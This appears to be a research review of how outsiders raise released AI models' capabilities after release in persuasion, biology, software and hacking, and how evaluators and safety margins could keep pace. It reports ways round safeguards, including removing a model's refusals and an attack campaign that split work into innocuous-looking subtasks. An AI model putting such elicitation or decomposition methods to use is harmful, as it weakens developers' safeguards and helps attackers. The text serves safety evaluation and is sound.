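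Two differences outside the table were larger than any gain in it. One came from having the model hold a conversation instead of writing a single 200-word message, which raised GPT-4o's persuasive effect by 2.9 points from 6.1 and GPT-4.5's by 3.6 points from 6.9. Most testers would already use a chat window, however, so switching to conversation would rarely produce a gain after release.

The other was an update by OpenAI, so it isn't a post-release gain. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. A test of the August version would still have been a poor guide to the model people were using under the same name seven months later.

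### More claims and less accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them use more factual claims in a conversation. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

Many of the added claims were wrong. Under the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points on the Llama models. Supervised fine-tuning raised it by about five percentage points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

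False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that keeps adding facts may eventually run out of reliable ones.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the best model, prompt, personalisation and post-training. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The 6.5-point difference doesn't measure the gain for any one model, because the 9.4-point average includes much weaker models.

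### Replications and later experiments

Averaged across seven newer models, the information prompt no longer worked better than a plain instruction to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same prompt in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The conversations were about the US minimum wage and college fees for immigrants without legal status.

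The results differed greatly between models. The table shows the second experiment, from November 2025. The figures are increases in the share of participants who took the chatbot's side, so they can't be compared with points on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 3.3 |
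| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

The standard errors are between about two and five points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. The drop for GPT-5 is more convincing because GPT-4.1's effect also fell with the information prompt in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

This result weakens the claim that one prompt reliably adds 27%, and it is a further reason to try several prompts on each model. A tester who used only the best prompt from the earlier study would have missed nearly half of GPT-5's effect. With better elicitation at release, testers would find most of this difference, since the plain prompt requires no new technique.

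Chen and colleagues also question whether facts explain persuasion. In the conversations they studied, using more sources and numbers was barely associated with attitude change, while suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, was strongly associated with it. The models chose their own tactics in response to each participant, so these associations don't show what caused the change.

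Fine-tuning has given mixed results too. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and showed the models' texts to 835 participants in the United States. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Further training the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added almost nothing.

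This seems to contradict the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning doesn't help, but the starting points were different. Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained the model on conspiracy websites, because it refused instructions to be persuasive even after being altered to refuse less. The 0.30 is the improvement over that version. Some of it may be recovery from poor training data, and no group read texts from the original Llama model for comparison. Participants also read fixed texts instead of conversing with the model. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, which is surprising because single messages from GPT-4o moved opinions by about 6 points in the larger study.

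### Speed, length and lasting effects

Several of the researchers behind the *Science* study have since compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of humans, including professional fundraisers and elite debaters who had hours of paid preparation.

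The models in this work normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. One part of the work limited them to about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, similar to the debaters. Under these limits, their effect fell by 4.2 points, from about 14, and they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. They were then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

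The restriction shows that the conditions a model works under can matter as much as the best prompt did in 2025. Like a small token budget in a cyber test, it prevents a model from showing some of what it can do. But the result only measures how much persuasiveness a model loses under the restriction, not whether it would gain any from writing longer replies than usual.

Listeners' willingness to change their minds presumably limits persuasion, but in these experiments the limit was above what expert humans achieved. Coached debaters, the best human group, moved opinions by 9.7 points. The need to be accurate doesn't seem to limit the models either, since participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

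Time reduces the effect much more. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A method that adds two points on the day of a conversation might therefore add only a fraction of a point by the following year, unless people talk to the model repeatedly. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

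None of these experiments compared the same model with and without tools such as web search, or let it plan a campaign over several conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ramani and colleagues in which a financial advice system divided the work among a conversational agent, an adviser, a moderator and a recovery agent. It did much better than single-agent systems and changed the user's view in 71% of applications. This measure differs from attitude change, so the result can't be compared with the gains from prompts and reward models. The prediction that tools and scaffolds add little in persuasion remains largely untested.

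### Novices writing laboratory protocols

In biology, the evidence looks very different depending on whether participants write a plan or carry it out. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery (producing a virus from genetic material). The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

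Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 raises the probability by a smaller factor, and how many more people could write a feasible protocol depends on how hard the task was to begin with. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group. If only 5% of the internet group succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 20%, which is also a large increase.

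AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It also had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores reflected what works. This makes the scale more credible, but the novices in the comparison did not have to follow their own protocols.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that second step in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned their 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

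| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference among regular attenders was statistically significant. The first row amounts to five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

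Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

Across the two trials, AI access multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7, of growing cells by about 1.8, and of completing the core tasks by about 0.8. The trials used different participants, tasks and models, and the 0.8 figure is very uncertain. Even so, one would expect this pattern if a good plan removes only one of several obstacles.

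### Why benchmark results did not carry over

The researchers chose the models in the laboratory trial for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. AISI likewise reports that the best models it tested were up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice on failed experiments. Such scores were evidently a poor guide to whether a novice using the model would finish the work. The few points that browsing and fine-tuning added to gpt-oss's biology scores are therefore weak evidence of any gain in laboratory work.

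One reason is that benchmarks use the questions an expert would ask, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Participants could get clear instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

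People may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells or equipment could have helped the model diagnose a problem. This suggests that the models had some unused capability that better user training might bring out. However, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

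### The missing comparison in biology

Neither biology trial kept the model fixed while changing its tools or scaffold. Hong and colleagues say their results should not be used to estimate what models could do with additional scaffolds or tools. The available models also changed during their trial, when GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out and participants gained access to them.

They describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot, had at most ten participants or were brief. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues also compared people with and without access to a model.

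A trial of better tools would need a third group using the same model with added tools, such as software for checking DNA sequences. It would also need about 430 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in completion of the core tasks. Growing cells would be a more practical outcome to measure because many novices manage it, but detecting a rise in success from 69% to 80% would still take about 240 people per group, more than took part in the entire 2025 trial.

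Measuring intermediate steps would give more information from each participant. Researchers could also focus on the step the tool is meant to improve. In the 2025 trial, wrong sequences and materials held people back in the DNA assembly task, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer such mistakes. A tool that corrected these mistakes could help considerably with that task without helping someone who keeps contaminating their cells.

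### Proportional gains from a low base

In proportional terms, persuasion does not clearly gain less than cyber operations. The reward model made the small Llama model about 50% more persuasive, while Wei and colleagues raised their small hacking agent's success rate by a little over 40%. In points, the gains were about 3 for persuasion and 23 for hacking. The two domains are not measured in a common unit, so neither comparison shows which gains more.

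The starting point affects how much a gain matters. A 50% increase in a small, fading effect on opinion still leaves a small, fading effect on each person, although a campaign could reach millions. In hacking, one additional success can be enough to get into a network. The persuasion experiments also paid participants, and it is unclear how many people would spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot without being paid.

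The methods also vary in cost. A new prompt costs almost nothing, but the reward model needed 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. Paying participants for that many conversations would cost about £100,000, assuming nine minutes each and the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid in their later work. AISI's policy is not to share such transcripts with outsiders, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Once a reward model exists, though, its owner can apply it to many persuading models at little extra cost.

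In persuasion, choosing among many candidate replies added 32% on open models, so the theory, which predicted that extra computation would add little, needs correction. The prediction was more accurate for leading models, where the same method added only 6%. Software scaffolds show a similar pattern.

The biology trials support the claim that a lack of practical skill limits how much a chatbot can help a novice. They don't show that post-release gains are small, because none of them measured those gains. If tools do help, the gains should appear first in work that novices can do on a computer, such as designing DNA and choosing materials, where the models in the 2025 trial made many of their mistakes.

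## Records of released models over time

The experiments so far compared setups that researchers had chosen in advance, usually over a few weeks or months. Leaderboards and published test scores cover longer periods, so they may show whether outsiders actually got more from released models over time. There are many such records for software, fewer for cyber operations and almost none for biology and persuasion.

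### Outside scaffolds on SWE-bench

In December 2025, AISI published a record of scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. It compares the strongest model at each date, run in a minimal ReAct agent, with the strongest agent, which combined a leading model with the best scaffold outside developers had built by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when outside scaffolds gave a success rate almost 40% higher. If this is a relative increase, it is the difference between solving 40% of the tasks and about 55%.

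In the minimal agent, even the newest and strongest model scored lower than the best agent from the previous generation. A tester who ran a new model in the minimal agent would therefore have recorded a lower score than outsiders were already getting from an older model.

The two lines have since moved closer together. AISI can't tell why, but gives three possible explanations: scaffolds may add less to newer models, scores may be nearing the benchmark's maximum, or scaffold builders may not yet have caught up with the latest models. Only the first would justify a smaller safety margin. If scores are near the maximum, scaffolds could still help on harder tasks, and if builders are behind, the gap will reopen once they catch up.

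The benchmark is becoming saturated. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, audited 254 public submissions, including 134 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The ten best agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed another 51, so together they solved 449, or 90%. A 40% relative improvement would take an agent from 65% to 91%, above that combined score, so some narrowing was inevitable.

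But scaffolds also seem to add less to newer models. A scaffold called epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than SWE-agent, a widely used alternative, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. Across all scaffolds, the gap between best and worst fell from 149 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 99 with Claude Sonnet 4. The smaller gap is still 20 percentage points, compared with about four in another collection of scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Teams chose their own models and put in different amounts of work, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

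There is less evidence on catching up. Liu and Han found no clear gain from a year's work on Claude Code, which suggests that waiting for better scaffolds would not have helped much. Together with METR's finding that elaborate scaffolds add little to recent models, this makes a real decline the most likely explanation for part of the convergence on software tasks.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

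SWE-bench covers one kind of work. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost on a wider range of tasks. On most benchmarks, the leaderboard's organisers ran models both in a generalist scaffold, where the model takes every action by writing Python code, and in a specialist scaffold made for that benchmark.

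The largest differences were in cost. In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year. At that rate, switching to the specialist scaffold would lower the price as much as roughly two years of algorithmic progress.

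On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialist scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the benchmark of web research and file reading, it made some models more accurate and others less accurate. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the scaffold changed. Gundlach and colleagues found about as many mixed effects like this as uniform improvements.

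They also used a regression to test whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy. They first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. They then predicted the logit from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price. The adjusted R² was 0.519, so price and benchmark accounted for about half of the variation.

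Next they refitted the regression with a separate term for each model, and then with a separate term for each scaffold instead. The scaffold terms improved the fit more. They kept the benchmark terms throughout because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Without those terms, a scaffold tested only on easy tasks would have looked excellent.

This doesn't mean that scaffolds generally matter more than models. Better models often cost more to run, so holding price constant probably removes some of the difference between models. The result also depends on which systems are sampled, and adding much older models would increase the share that models explain.

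Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reached a different result from the same leaderboard in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They modelled success or failure on each task in 29,923 runs and did not adjust for price. They found roughly even odds that models varied more than scaffolds, and an 84% probability that scaffolds differed more than models in which tasks they solved. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, too few for a precise estimate in either analysis.

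*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the pairing can matter on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The study tested agents on 39 tasks from a corrected version of CORE-Bench, in which the agent has to rerun the code behind published research.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, made for the benchmark | 51% | 100% |
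| OpenCode | 85% | 82% |
| The developer's own (Codex or Claude Code) | 95% | 92% |

The runs used different reasoning settings, but chance is unlikely to explain a 44-point gap for GPT-5.4. In CORE-Agent, models often abandoned the original code and tried to read the answer off a chart, which worked only about half the time. A tester who relied on CORE-Agent would have missed almost half of the tasks GPT-5.4 could solve, but could have avoided this at release by also trying OpenAI's own scaffold.

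Nadgir and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 could each solve all 39 tasks if someone picked the right scaffold for each one. A user with a reliable verifier could get close to this by running several scaffolds and keeping whichever answer passed. Some of the benefit would come just from making more attempts.

### Baselines and overfitting

Gundlach and colleagues measure all gains relative to the generalist scaffold. They point out that many scaffolds would look "comparatively amazing" next to a baseline without tools. A stronger baseline would make the gains look smaller. The leaderboard's own paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), reports that generalist scaffolds lose substantial accuracy in exchange for working on every benchmark, so the comparison probably overstates the gains from specialist scaffolds.

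Specialist scaffolds may also be overfitted, meaning they are tuned to the quirks of one benchmark and would do less well elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this risk. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites an extreme case from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in which an official scaffold gave the model worked examples that overlapped with the test questions.

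Faulty tasks can distort the comparison further. In the original CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors and 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. An outside researcher submitted a near-perfect result with Claude Code, but part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand.

The leaderboard's benchmarks cover software repair, programming contests, web browsing, customer service and scientific code. None tests a dangerous ability such as hacking, hazardous biology or persuasion. On Cybench, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found a much smaller cost gap between two scaffolds with similar results. One solved 17 exercises at a median cost of $0.56 each, and the other solved 18 at $1.96.

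The leaderboard also can't show improvement over time, because it has too few scaffolds from different dates. It supports the narrower conclusion that the same released model can perform very differently depending on the software around it.

### InterCode from 2023 to 2026

InterCode CTF, the set of 100 high-school hacking exercises that Wei and colleagues used, has a longer record of published scores, which rose from 40% to 95% in about 16 months. The table gives the main results, most of which Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) collected in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

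| Published | System | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 in the original scaffold | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| March 2024 | Gemini 1.0, tested by Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| September 2024 | EnIGMA, a scaffold with interactive security tools | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o with planning by o1-preview, five attempts | 81 of 85 | 95% |
| August 2025 | Qwen3-32B in an updated EnIGMA, one attempt | 60 of 91 | 66% |
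| August 2025 | The same model after fine-tuning | 75 of 91 | 82% |

The table's rows differ in model, scaffold, number of attempts and even exercises. Turtayev and colleagues ran enough comparisons of their own to separate the effects of most of these differences on the rise to 95%.

In a setup close to the original, with one attempt per exercise, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 exercises and GPT-4o solved 26, so the newer model doesn't explain the improvement. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 49, but in the final system it only wrote the plan.

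Dropping exercises explains some of the rise. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100, mostly because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. An agent that solves the same 40 exercises in both sets would score 40% on the full set and 47% on the smaller one. EnIGMA, which solved 72, could score as high as 85% on the smaller set, which would cut the later system's lead from 23 points to about 11.

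Allowing ten attempts instead of one helped more, raising the number of exercises solved from 40 to 53 for GPT-4 and from 26 to 43 for GPT-4o. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, had already observed that people and agents rarely solve such challenges on the first attempt.

The scaffold contributed the most. When GPT-4o did all the work in the new scaffold, including the planning, the agent solved 79 exercises in at most five attempts. That is 36 more than the same model solved in the old scaffold with ten attempts, a gain of 42 percentage points. With o1-preview doing the planning, the agent solved only two more.

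The old scaffold showed the model only its last five actions, cut each result to 500 characters and stopped after ten turns. The new one kept the full history, allowed 30 turns, installed common security tools and had the model write out its reasoning before each command. It also used an OpenAI feature that forces replies into a fixed format. The gain came from many small improvements. The model solved eight fewer exercises without the fixed-format feature, and three or four fewer when the researchers removed any one of the other additions they tested.

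Some of the gain may not carry over to other exercises, because the researchers improved the agent by studying its failures on the same exercises they used for the final score. They also suspected that the models had seen some answers in training, because an agent based on GPT-3.5 sometimes produced flags from unrelated exercises. To check, they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything. It got nine right, but seven of those exercises were probably just easy, so the test was largely inconclusive.

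The 2025 results measure the effect of fine-tuning with the scaffold and number of attempts held fixed. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 accounts of how people had solved past hacking exercises. With these accounts as a guide, two copies of a DeepSeek model simulated hacking sessions, one acting as the hacker and the other as the computer. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on 9,464 of these sessions.

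Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 16.5 points on InterCode, 8.8 on NYU CTF and 12.5 on Cybench. These gains are much larger than those OpenAI got from training gpt-oss on hacking exercises. Part of the difference may be that gpt-oss was already a trained agent, whereas some of the models here could barely use the scaffold before fine-tuning. One small model, which had been trained for software repair and at first couldn't even follow instructions, went from 0% to 46% on InterCode. But Qwen2.5-32B, which started with about the same InterCode score as Qwen3-32B, gained only 3.3 points. Fine-tuning can add a lot in cyber operations, but the amount is hard to predict from the starting score.

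InterCode can measure only small further gains in leading models, but it remains useful for weaker ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), for example, uses it to test small models that people can run on their own computers.

### Dated gains from unchanged models

The GPT-4o result is the clearest dated case in which outsiders got much more from an unchanged model. Turtayev and colleagues used the version OpenAI dated August 6, 2024, and published their result on December 3, less than four months later. Because they named the exact version, a silent update can't explain the gain. But nothing in their scaffold depended on a discovery made after August. Writing out reasoning before acting was a published technique by 2023, so a diligent tester could have found most of this latent capability on release day.

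In an earlier case, Meta published a set of security tests in April 2024 on which models did poorly. About two months later, in June, Google's Project Zero reported that a better-designed agent had raised the top score from 5% to 100% on one type of software flaw and from 24% to 76% on another. The top scores before and after may come from different models.

The SWE-bench record includes three submissions of the scaffold epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. This 23-point gain may not come from scaffold work alone, because Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under that name and the submissions' labels don't reliably distinguish them. For the five pairs of scaffold and model that appear more than once, the median difference between the best and worst submission was only 5.4 points.

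Most later cyber cases come from researchers testing their own scaffolds. Deng and colleagues, for example, reported a 24-point gain with GPT-5.2. Evidence from real attacks is less precise. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. The group's framework connected the model to ordinary security tools and split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic gave no comparison with the same model outside the framework, so the size of the framework's contribution is unknown.

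There seems to be no public record of one model's performance in biology or persuasion as methods improved. The closest cases are the fine-tuned version of Evo 2 in biology and the small Llama model with a reward model in persuasion. Both original models were public and both gains came after release, but each case is a single experiment.

The absence of such records for biology and persuasion is only weak evidence that gains are smaller there. Anyone can rerun a hacking exercise or a software repair task for a few dollars and post the score, whereas evaluators keep hazardous biology questions private and persuasion tests need paid participants. Even if models gained equally in all four domains, most of the recorded cases would come from software and cyber operations.

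### Selection, missing failures and silent updates

Teams choose whether to submit to a leaderboard, and those with disappointing results have little reason to. Suppose 50 teams build equally good scaffolds, and luck varies their scores with a standard deviation of two points. The highest-scoring one will on average look about 4.5 points better than it is. A chart that follows only the best agent at each date, as AISI's does, includes some of this luck. The gap in late 2024 is too large to be luck alone, but a gap of a few points could be.

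Comparing scores from separate papers is even riskier. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) compares published results on NYU CTF, 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA, and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's division of labour among agents. *CTFusion* (2026) ran both scaffolds with the same three models, and EnIGMA scored higher with each, by between 1.7 and 5 points. Reading the published scores as a record of scaffold improvement would therefore put the two in the wrong order.

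*CTFusion* also tested the agents in live competitions, before any solutions were published. GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA solved 19.4% of the old NYU exercises but only 9.7% of the live ones. The live exercises may have been harder. But if models have memorized old solutions, a long-running benchmark will overstate what they can do against a new target.

Records of successes also don't show how often attempts fail. Liu and colleagues had only one run for each SWE-bench submission, so they couldn't tell how often the same agent would repeat its result. Reports of real attacks have the same problem on a larger scale. A company can count the intrusions it detects, but not the operators who gave up because the model kept failing, or those who succeeded unnoticed. Without those numbers, a rise in reported attacks could reflect a more capable setup, more people trying, or better detection.

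Finally, the model itself may change. Only 61 of the 134 submissions on SWE-bench Verified had a single usable model label, and some gave different labels to the same model. Even a correct product name may not identify the model, because a developer can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Someone unaware of the update who compared GPT-4o's persuasion scores from before and after would have credited users with OpenAI's improvement. Open-weight models avoid this problem, since anyone can keep the original file and test it again years later.

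## How later gains shorten the warning interval

Outside researchers raised the score of an unchanged version of GPT-4o on the InterCode hacking exercises by 42 percentage points in under four months. How worrying such a gain is depends on how far the model was from a capability threshold at release and how quickly people can close that distance. A simple calculation can use these two quantities to estimate the time left before the model reaches the threshold, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured all the inputs for a single model.

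### A worked example

If a released model's score rises at a steady rate, then:

time to threshold = (threshold score − score at release) / points gained per year

AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 percentage points. Suppose the developer will add stronger safeguards once the success rate reaches 20%, a figure invented for this example. The model would gain the 15 points it needs after 2.8 doublings, when the budget reaches about 14 million tokens.

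If a user keeps spending the amount that 2 million tokens cost on release day, and the price per token falls tenfold a year, the number of tokens they can buy doubles about 3.3 times a year. The success rate then rises by about 18 points a year and reaches the threshold after ten months.

The tenfold fall in price is an assumption. AISI doesn't say how fast token prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues' tenfold estimate includes savings from switching to newer models, so the price of running one old model probably falls more slowly.

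| Change to the example | Time to threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 10 months |
| Prices fall threefold a year | 21 months |
| The provider of a closed model never cuts its price | Never, at constant spending |
| The user pays seven times as much per task | None |
| Someone publishes a scaffold that adds 10 points | Just over 3 months |
| Each doubling of the budget adds only 0.1 points | 45 years |

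The fourth row matters most for safety because, at the prices AISI paid, using 14 million tokens would cost an attacker only a few dollars more per attempt. For anyone willing to pay that, the model is over the threshold on release day.

Falling prices matter more when an ability is expensive to use. At the assumed rate, an attack that needs $1 million of computation today would cost $1,000 in three years, so many more people could afford it.

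Attackers who can restart the task could instead make five attempts with 2 million tokens each, using 10 million tokens in total. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 23%.

The example also assumes that gains arrive gradually, but a new scaffold raises the score on the day someone publishes it. A single gain as large as GPT-4o's on InterCode would take the hypothetical model past the threshold.

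### Flat curves and human trials

The last row of the table resembles the result on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, where extra computation added almost nothing. In practice, extra computation alone would never take such a model over the threshold.

The model could still cross the threshold in less than 45 years. Removing gpt-oss's refusals, for example, greatly raised its score on one biology test with no increase in the inference budget. Methods of improvement work at different rates, and the fastest one available to an attacker determines how much time is left.

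The calculation fails when the threshold depends on what people can do with a model, as OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology does. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, and benchmark scores are only a proxy for that. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial came closer to a direct measurement, but its plausible range ran from AI lowering the success rate to AI more than doubling it. If the threshold were a doubling of success, the model might already be past it or might give no help at all. No trial has measured how quickly the effect grows after release, so both the distance to the threshold and the rate of approach are unknown.

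Human trials also use up some of the warning time they are meant to provide. If a trial took six months from planning to publication and the model reached the threshold ten months after planning began, four months would remain for a response.

In biology, the need for materials and laboratory skill could make the warning interval longer than a benchmark suggests, although evaluators would find it harder to tell when the interval had started.

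### Crossing a threshold without a new sign

Outsiders usually get some warning of a stronger model, because its developer needs a large training run, announces the release and publishes new test results. A gain after release may come with none of these signs, for example when the provider cuts its prices or an attacker writes a better scaffold and keeps it private. Wei and colleagues' improvements to a hacking agent took at most eight hours on one rented chip, so monitoring for large training runs would not detect them.

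In 2023, Epoch AI identified gains after release as a distinctive problem for regulation, because so many people can afford to enhance a model, possibly in ways its developer didn't anticipate. The provider of a closed model can monitor the requests it receives, but nobody can do this for a model with open weights.

In the worked example, the developer's records would still show a 5% success rate ten months after release. Without a new model or a retest, the first sign of danger might be an attack. The warning interval would then be zero, even though ten months had passed since the test.

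Retesting detects post-release gains only if testers update the budget, tools and scaffold each time. Repeating the original test with 2 million tokens would again give about 5%, because the weights haven't changed. A tester who kept spending constant could instead buy about 6.3 million tokens after six months, and would measure about 14%.

Testing a newer model isn't a full substitute for testing an older one either. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An older model that is weaker on average could still be the better choice for a particular attack.

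A small test budget can also make progress between models look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the trend in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A developer who extrapolates from the smaller budget may expect the next model to cross a threshold later than it will.

### What generous testing and defenders can change

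Better tests at release would remove much of the surprise. A tester who gave the hypothetical model 50 million tokens would measure 30% and know on release day that the model exceeded the 20% threshold. Attackers with small budgets would still have to wait ten months for prices to fall, and the developer could spend those months strengthening safeguards. Most of the gains in the scaffold and budget experiments were latent capability, which is a strong argument against the claim that post-release gains are unpredictable.

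Generous testing works less well against attackers who can outspend the tester. If the threshold were 40%, a model would still fall 10 points short in the test with 50 million tokens, while someone who paid for about 180 million tokens could already reach it. Generous testing also can't reveal the effect of a scaffold that nobody has invented, or of fine-tuning data that the tester doesn't have.

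Defenders can use the same gains. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives cyber defenders an advantage that may be temporary. In the worked example, a software company that can afford 50 million tokens per task today is about 17 months ahead of an attacker who can afford only 2 million, and could use that time to find and fix flaws in its own software.

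The lead disappears if the attacker has as much money as the defender. It also depends on defensive work gaining as much from computation as attacks do, and Kassianik and colleagues' mixed results don't settle whether it does. Finding a flaw helps only if someone installs the repair. OpenAI itself lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have persisted for decades.

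### Margins, buffers and curves

Another way to gain time is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. METR's example evaluation protocol does this with a safety margin for later enhancements. Under Epoch AI's similar "safety buffer", the developer would introduce protective measures at a lower level of ability than the one currently considered hazardous.

The right size for a margin depends on how fast the model's score can rise and how long a response takes:

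margin = points gained per year × years needed to respond

With scores rising by 18 points a year, a developer that needs six months' warning would need a 9-point margin, so it would introduce safeguards at 11% instead of 20%. In a domain where scores rose by 2 points a year, a 1-point margin would give the same warning. A uniform margin would therefore give much less warning in domains where scores rise faster.

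The rate is hard to estimate. A margin based on the eight points that METR added to GPT-4 in 2024 would cover only about half of the 15-point distance in the worked example. Even a good estimate for scaffolds is little help in predicting the effect of a larger budget, so a single margin would have to cover several methods.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in the scale of training. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It lacked methods to predict the margin with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning is weaker for post-release gains, which can come in jumps.

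The same review shows a trade-off between frequent tests and thorough ones. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and used the extra time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Frequent tests with poor elicitation could miss more than thorough tests run less often.

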